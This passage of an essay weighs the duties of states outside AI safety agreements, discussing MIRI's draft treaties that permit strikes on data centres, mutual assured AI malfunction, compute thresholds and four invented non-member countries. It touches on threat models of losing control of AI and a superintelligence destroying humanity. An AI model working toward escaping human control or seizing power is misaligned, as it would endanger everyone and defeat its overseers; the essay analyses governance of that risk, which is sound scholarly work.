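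Part of this case is now weaker. McBride and Thierer cited research that AI was unlikely to create new biological or chemical threats, but within a year companies were adding safeguards because they could no longer rule this out. The difficulty of verification is a good objection to a treaty that relies on trust, but it does not show that the danger is small, and it is also a reason to worry about what rivals are building. A country's wish to stay ahead explains why it gains by refusing, but does not justify the refusal to the people its systems might endanger.

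If nobody can tell whether a rival is complying with a treaty, a state that accepts strict limits may make itself weaker without making anyone safer. That could justify refusing the treaty even if the danger is large.

### Whether a low estimate makes refusal reasonable

Many informed experts think a loss of control over AI is unlikely, so a government that agrees with them is not irrational by Christiano's test. Other states cannot call its refusal to join unreasonable just because they think a loss of control is more likely.

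The excuse covers only the disputed danger, so the government cannot use doubts about extinction to reject rules against AI-assisted cyberattacks, which are already happening, or safeguards against biological weapons. It also has to explain why its estimate of the danger is low enough to excuse refusal. Even the sceptical group's figure of 0.12 percent amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths. That number cannot by itself justify bombing anyone, but it is a strong reason for a government to test the systems built on its territory and let others examine the results.

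A government can therefore have good reason to refuse to stop development but no good reason to refuse all outside checks. If it is confident that its systems are safe, it should expect an inspection to support its case. It may fear that inspectors would steal its designs, as the neighbours of the virus laboratory might steal research, but then it should propose inspectors it can trust or a method that protects its secrets. If it rejects every method of checking and offers none of its own, its low estimate of the danger no longer makes its refusal reasonable. Other states would then have grounds to withhold chips or equipment until it allowed some form of checking, though they still would not have the evidence needed to justify an attack.

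## Outsiders in proposed AI safety agreements

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system may be, so a government that trains powerful systems and refuses all inspections breaks no AI treaty. Researchers have drafted treaties that would set limits, and two of the drafts would let members bomb data centres in countries that never joined.

### Binding rules in December 2026

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. Its parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and giving people a way to complain. The treaty leaves out national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It would therefore do little to stop a dangerous training project,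 even in a country that had joined.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence places its duties on "each Party". Article 25 encourages parties to help other states follow the treaty's terms and join, but gives no one the power to pressure them. The treaty is not in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

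The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, so an American or Chinese company can come under it even though its government never agreed to it. Like the EU's carbon border charge, the Act reaches foreign companies only through the European market, so a laboratory that keeps its system out of Europe can ignore it. The customary duty to prevent serious harm abroad binds every state and could plausibly cover a reckless AI project, but that would be a new use of the rule.

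The United States and China have so far reached only understandings. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026) and planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury Secretary announced (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

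### A draft treaty that allows strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's website hosts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors admit they are not well versed in international law. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

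Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They would also let a new international agency monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article I reserves for members the AI chips that could lead to superintelligence, and denies them to other states "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Under Article VI, members should normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement.

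Article XII of the draft allows *Protective Actions* against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. A member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to change a government or take territory.

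A single member may decide to act, and the agency's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. The Executive Council has seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. If it finds an attack unjustified, it can impose extra monitoring, make the attacker give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Oddly, a member can bomb a suspicious site without asking the Executive Council, though inspecting the same site requires approval from a majority of it.

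Under Article XV, a member may leave with a year's notice. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment, and afterwards it remains exposed to Protective Actions like any other outsider.

The draft justifies this as self-defence. Article XII cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and states that the speed and scale of the danger may require members to act first. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the website, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that any government that understood the danger would want to join, because superintelligence would kill its own people too. They accept that a reckless leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might take the gamble. They argue that the major powers should therefore tell such a leader in advance that they would treat the attempt as a threat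 to their lives. If the leader went ahead anyway and the response led to war, they think saving the human race would justify the war.

### Later proposals, and sabotage without a treaty

MIRI researchers have since drafted a second version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which keeps Article XII almost word for word but puts different states in charge. Its Executive Council starts with the United States and China, which may later admit others. The Council must reach consensus before an inspection. It can also amend the agreement by consensus, whereas the book's draft lets any member block an amendment.

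This reflects where the chips and companies are. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. But their version gives outsiders and small members less protection. The United States would hold one of the two seats on the council that reviewed an American strike, and could block condemnation if that also requires consensus.

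*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a gentler arrangement, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require strict oversight of systems above a threshold of computing power. A network of government safety institutes would oversee audits of each developer's models, security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. A country could therefore keep building large systems as long as they passed the audits.

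The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so one treaty could permit a project that another would forbid. This makes it harder to tell an outsider that any reasonable government would accept a particular limit.

Some writers expect states to use force whether or not anyone signs a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a form of deterrence modelled on the Cold War nuclear balance. Each great power can sabotage a rival's most threatening AI project, for example by cyberattack, so each has reason not to start one. They say they are describing incentives, not advocating attacks.

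*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that such deterrence could slow both sides down. But it argues that if developers learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, and the balance will become dangerously unstable.

A prediction that powerful states will sabotage outsiders does not give anyone permission to do so, even if it is correct. The prediction still matters when choosing between treaties, because if these states would sabotage outsiders anyway, an agreement that makes them publish their reasons and face a review might leave outsiders safer than no agreement.

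### How a non-member could undo an agreement

The most direct way for an outsider to undermine an agreement is to build a superintelligence, which requires a great many advanced chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the large majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. MIRI's technical governance team therefore argues in an article that a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies could keep nearly every outsider from making its own chips. The chips an outsider already had would also wear out.

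But an outsider might already own enough chips, smuggle more in, or rent them over the internet from a member's data centre. To prevent this, the drafts would require members to move their large clusters into monitored buildings and check what the chips are used for. The approach looks workable as long as dangerous systems need thousands of chips.

Better algorithms could shorten the time an unmonitored cluster needs to produce a capable system. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year. A cluster of 16 H100s, just small enough to escape monitoring, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations at half its top speed. After two years of that trend, it could produce an equally capable system in a little over five months, and after four years, in about 18 days. Progress can also come suddenly.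 The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

Both MIRI drafts therefore ban much research on training methods. Members must also stop their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping such work abroad, but an outsider's researchers remain free to continue it. MIRI's team thinks a country with few chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage. That is plausible, since the trend came from a worldwide field with huge amounts of computing power, and a small group working alone would probably be slower. It would be less plausible if hundreds of leading researchers moved to that country.

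People and companies have reasons to move to countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so one country could gain a lot by hiring a few dozen of the best. A company outside the agreement would save the cost of complying and could undercut its competitors, who might then lobby their own governments to leave the agreement. MIRI's team suggests that members ban imports of AI services from outside. This would remove much of the commercial reason to move, but it would not stop a government that wanted a powerful system for its army.

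Outsiders do some harm even if they develop no AI themselves. Members have to monitor them, and a member that wants to cheat can move its forbidden research to a country without inspectors. The cost of monitoring falls most heavily on the first few members, so MIRI's team wants rich countries to pay it early on.

### Four countries outside

Suppose that most countries with advanced chips have joined an agreement that bans very large training runs and provides for inspections. Four invented countries have stayed out. Arvela has no advanced computing and is happy to be safer. Bastria runs large training projects and sincerely believes they are safe. Corvia shares the members' fears but refuses to join because the members keep the benefits of AI for themselves. Delmark is the world's leading AI power, and the members went ahead without it.

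A strict voluntarist would say none of the four outsiders owes anything under the treaty, though all are bound by customary duties such as preventing serious harm abroad. The other theories differ more.

| | Fair play | Preventing harm | Duty of justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvela | Owes a small share if it values the safety | Must not shelter dangerous projects | Owes modest help it can afford |
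| Bastria | Owes nothing if it sincerely sees no benefit | Must take care and let others check | Must give good reasons and an alternative |
| Corvia | Owes nothing on unjust terms | Must not build dangerous systems | Must propose fairer terms |
| Delmark | Owes a large share if it values the others' restraint | Owes the most care | Must negotiate and carry a heavy burden |

### Arvela, which has no chips

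Arvela is a free rider, but it owes very little. The book's draft divides the agency's costs on a scale derived from the UN's, on which the poorest countries each pay 0.001 percent of the budget. If inspections cost $1 billion a year, that share would be $10,000. Nozick would deny that Arvela owes even this. Lefkowitz's earlier view implies that it does, since Arvela's officials value the safety and think it worth the price. If Arvela is very poor, a duty of justice may not require it to pay anything.

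The members that fund the inspectors may ask Arvela for the money and may exclude it from extras such as free computing time. They may not impose an embargo, because it would cost Arvela thousands of times the debt and the members can easily manage without the payment.

Members may be much firmer with Arvela if a company banned from training a large system at home offers to build its data centre there. If Arvela's government knowingly agrees, it lets someone use its territory to endanger other countries. Any country at risk may then object, though the treaty's agency is the best body to investigate. Members may stop chips bound for the data centre and insist on inspection. If Arvela cannot tell what the company is doing, members should first offer to help it find out.

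Even so, members should be careful about what they withhold. The book's draft also requires members to get the agency's permission before selling outsiders ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the chips in most phones and laptops. The agency has a reason to track these chips, but if it used this power to deny Arvela computers, it would be punishing people who endanger nobody.

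### Bastria, which believes its projects are safe

Bastria is an objector and may also be an endangering state. Fair play gives the members only a weak claim against Bastria, because it thinks their scheme does not protect it from anything. The duty to prevent harm still applies, so Bastria must investigate the risks of its own projects and let others examine the results.

Whether Bastria must also stop depends on what anyone can establish about the danger its systems pose. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that tests for dangerous abilities are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A system that cannot answer hard questions about biology probably won't help a novice make a weapon, but one that answers them well may still not be dangerous. Bastria could therefore use such a test to clear a weak system of one particular danger, but its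 neighbours could not use it to prove that a strong system justified an attack.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would make developers prove that their systems are safe. It seems right to require this proof before selling Bastria more chips, since nobody owes it a supply. But it would be wrong to bomb its data centres just because it had not provided that proof, since the burden of proof should not fall on the people who might be killed there.

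The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would suit Bastria better than a ban. Bastria could join, keep training and let auditors test its claim that the work is safe. If it refused, and proposed no other check, members could cut off its access to chips, remote computing and specialised equipment. An international body should make that decision, because Bastria's commercial rivals would profit from the cutoff. Justifying sabotage or a missile strike would require much stronger evidence.

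The theories disagree most about such a strike. McMahan would hold that people who knowingly run a risky project are liable to attack even if they made an honest mistake, while philosophers who think liability requires blame would allow attacking them only as a lesser evil. If Bastria is a democracy, Besson would say it has no duty to obey the treaty it refused, unless its projects violated absolute human rights. She could still accept that it must not endanger people abroad.

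### Corvia, which wants a share

Corvia objects to how the benefits are divided. Suppose that safety is worth 10 to each of ten countries, that they get it only if none of them builds a superintelligence, and that each loses 4 by giving up the attempt. Each of the nine members also gains 3 from running approved AI systems on chips that Corvia cannot buy. Compared with no restraint, each member is 9 better off and Corvia is 6 better off. If all ten countries shared the gain from approved systems equally, each would get 2.7.

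Corvia therefore has a serious complaint worth 2.7, but the common safety is worth 10 to every country, including Corvia. It may refuse to pay dues or accept the members' votes until they offer fairer terms. But it may not start building a dangerous system to force them to share, because that would risk everyone's lives to gain bargaining power.

Christiano's test would protect Corvia if it proposed a workable way to share the benefits and stayed within the safety limits in the meantime. On Stilz's view, the members could make Corvia's refusal unreasonable by improving their offer. MIRI's team recommends giving new members access to the coalition's computers, technical help, and lower costs for poor countries. Corvia could reasonably ask for this in writing, because a promise provides little assurance if two great powers can amend it without Corvia's vote.

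Withholding chips is the mildest pressure on Bastria, but it is also what Corvia is complaining about. Article I makes the problem worse by reserving the restricted chips for members. On its face, this would shut Corvia out even if it obeyed every limit and admitted every inspector. The rule compels states to join, although safety requires only that they show restraint. The ozone treaty avoided this by letting members treat an outsider that followed the same controls as if it had joined, and an AI treaty could do the same.

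Until the members fix their terms, they have a weak claim to enforce anything on Corvia except the ban on dangerous projects. Even that ban should be enforced by an agency that gives Corvia a seat, or at least a hearing.

### Delmark, which leads

Delmark has the strongest duty of the four. Its companies are closest to building the dangerous system, it can best afford safeguards, and every other country's restraint increases its lead. If it has helped make others afraid of its rivals' projects while rushing to build its own, it can hardly claim that it sees no value in the scheme. The theories of harm and justice both imply that it must accept checks, negotiate limits and put more into safety than anyone else.

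Delmark is also the country that others are least able to coerce. If it has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council, it can deter an air strike and veto sanctions. An attack might start the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, so it would fail the test of necessity even if Delmark's leaders were liable. A philosopher who looks at results and one who looks at rights can therefore both oppose an attack, the first because of the likely catastrophe and the second because it would wrong millions of bystanders, though not Delmark itself.

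Peaceful pressure has better prospects. Delmark probably relies on some foreign suppliers, as American chip designers rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. If those suppliers acted together, they could slow its AI development without taking anything it owned. This would be risky for them, because Delmark could retaliate with tariffs or withdraw military protection, and it might eventually build its own factories. A broad coalition would have a better right to organise the pressure than a rival hoping to take the lead.

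Delmark's absence also weakens the case against Bastria. If Delmark's projects are more dangerous, stopping only Bastria's leaves most of the risk in place. Bastria still has no right to add to the danger, but it can fairly ask why anyone would use force on it while leaving Delmark's larger projects alone. Scher and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting their proposed agreement with both leading powers.

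### Judging Article XII

One virtue of Article XII is that it applies to members as well as outsiders, so a state does not become a target merely by staying out. Arvela would have nothing to fear from it, and neither would Corvia as long as it built nothing dangerous. The article also limits what attackers may do and says when they must stop, restrictions that states using force don't usually face.

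Its weakest point is its standard of evidence. "Credible evidence" is a low standard for killing people, and Article II of the book's draft lowers it further by requiring members to assume that any unauthorised project above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit, to train DeepSeek-R1, a model it released in January 2025. If Bastria trained a similar model today, members could presume that it was trying to build something able to destroy humanity, although people have used DeepSeek-R1 for almost two years without any such result.

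A low limit leaves room for error, as its defenders point out. Nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and better methods will get far more out of the same computation than they did for DeepSeek-R1. That is a good reason for members to accept a low limit themselves and to stop selling chips to countries above it. But a limit deliberately set below the dangerous level will catch many harmless projects, so crossing it cannot by itself justify a strike.

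The self-defence argument is stronger than its critics may think, because it does not require Yudkowsky and Soares to be right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. A leader who builds superintelligence for a 95 percent chance of power imposes a 5 percent chance of death on people abroad who will not share that power. Those people may defend themselves, but they would still need to show that this particular project carries such a risk and that an attack would reduce it. They would also face a legal obstacle, since training a system is not an armed attack under the UN Charter. Members of an agreement may promise one another to treat a strike as lawful, but the Charter takes priority over other treaties, and the promise cannot bind a state that has not joined. That state may call the strike aggression and fight back.

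Another objection is that a single member can decide to act without a Council vote. Scher and colleagues reply that AI develops quickly and that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its own security. They also think an explicit threat deters better than a vague one and lets the drafters restrict its use. Speed is a good reason for an emergency exception, but large training runs usually take weeks or months, so the Council would often have time to vote first. A vote might prompt the target to hide its work or speed it up. However, Article XII already expects members to try sanctions first, and those give far more warning.

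A treaty cannot physically stop a great power from attacking, but it need not make attacking easier. Under Article XII, members promise not to retaliate against a strike that meets the article's conditions, and under Article I they promise not to obstruct reasonable measures against outsiders. An attacker would therefore face less resistance than it does now, at least until the review. Bastria may lose more protection when other countries agree to stand aside than it gains from Article XII's limits.

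Under Article XV, a state that joins accepts the exit terms in advance, so even a voluntarist could hold it to its promise to give up its chips. But these terms may keep Bastria from joining. It faces possible strikes whether it stays out or joins and later leaves, and joining would also commit it to giving up its chips if it left.

Article XII would be easier to defend if the agreement required clear and convincing evidence about the particular project before any use of force, and a Council vote without the accuser whenever there was time. The agreement could also let a non-member that obeyed the limits and admitted inspectors buy chips on the same terms as members. It could make an attacker compensate the victims of a mistaken strike, since the penalties now in the draft would punish the attacker without paying the victims.
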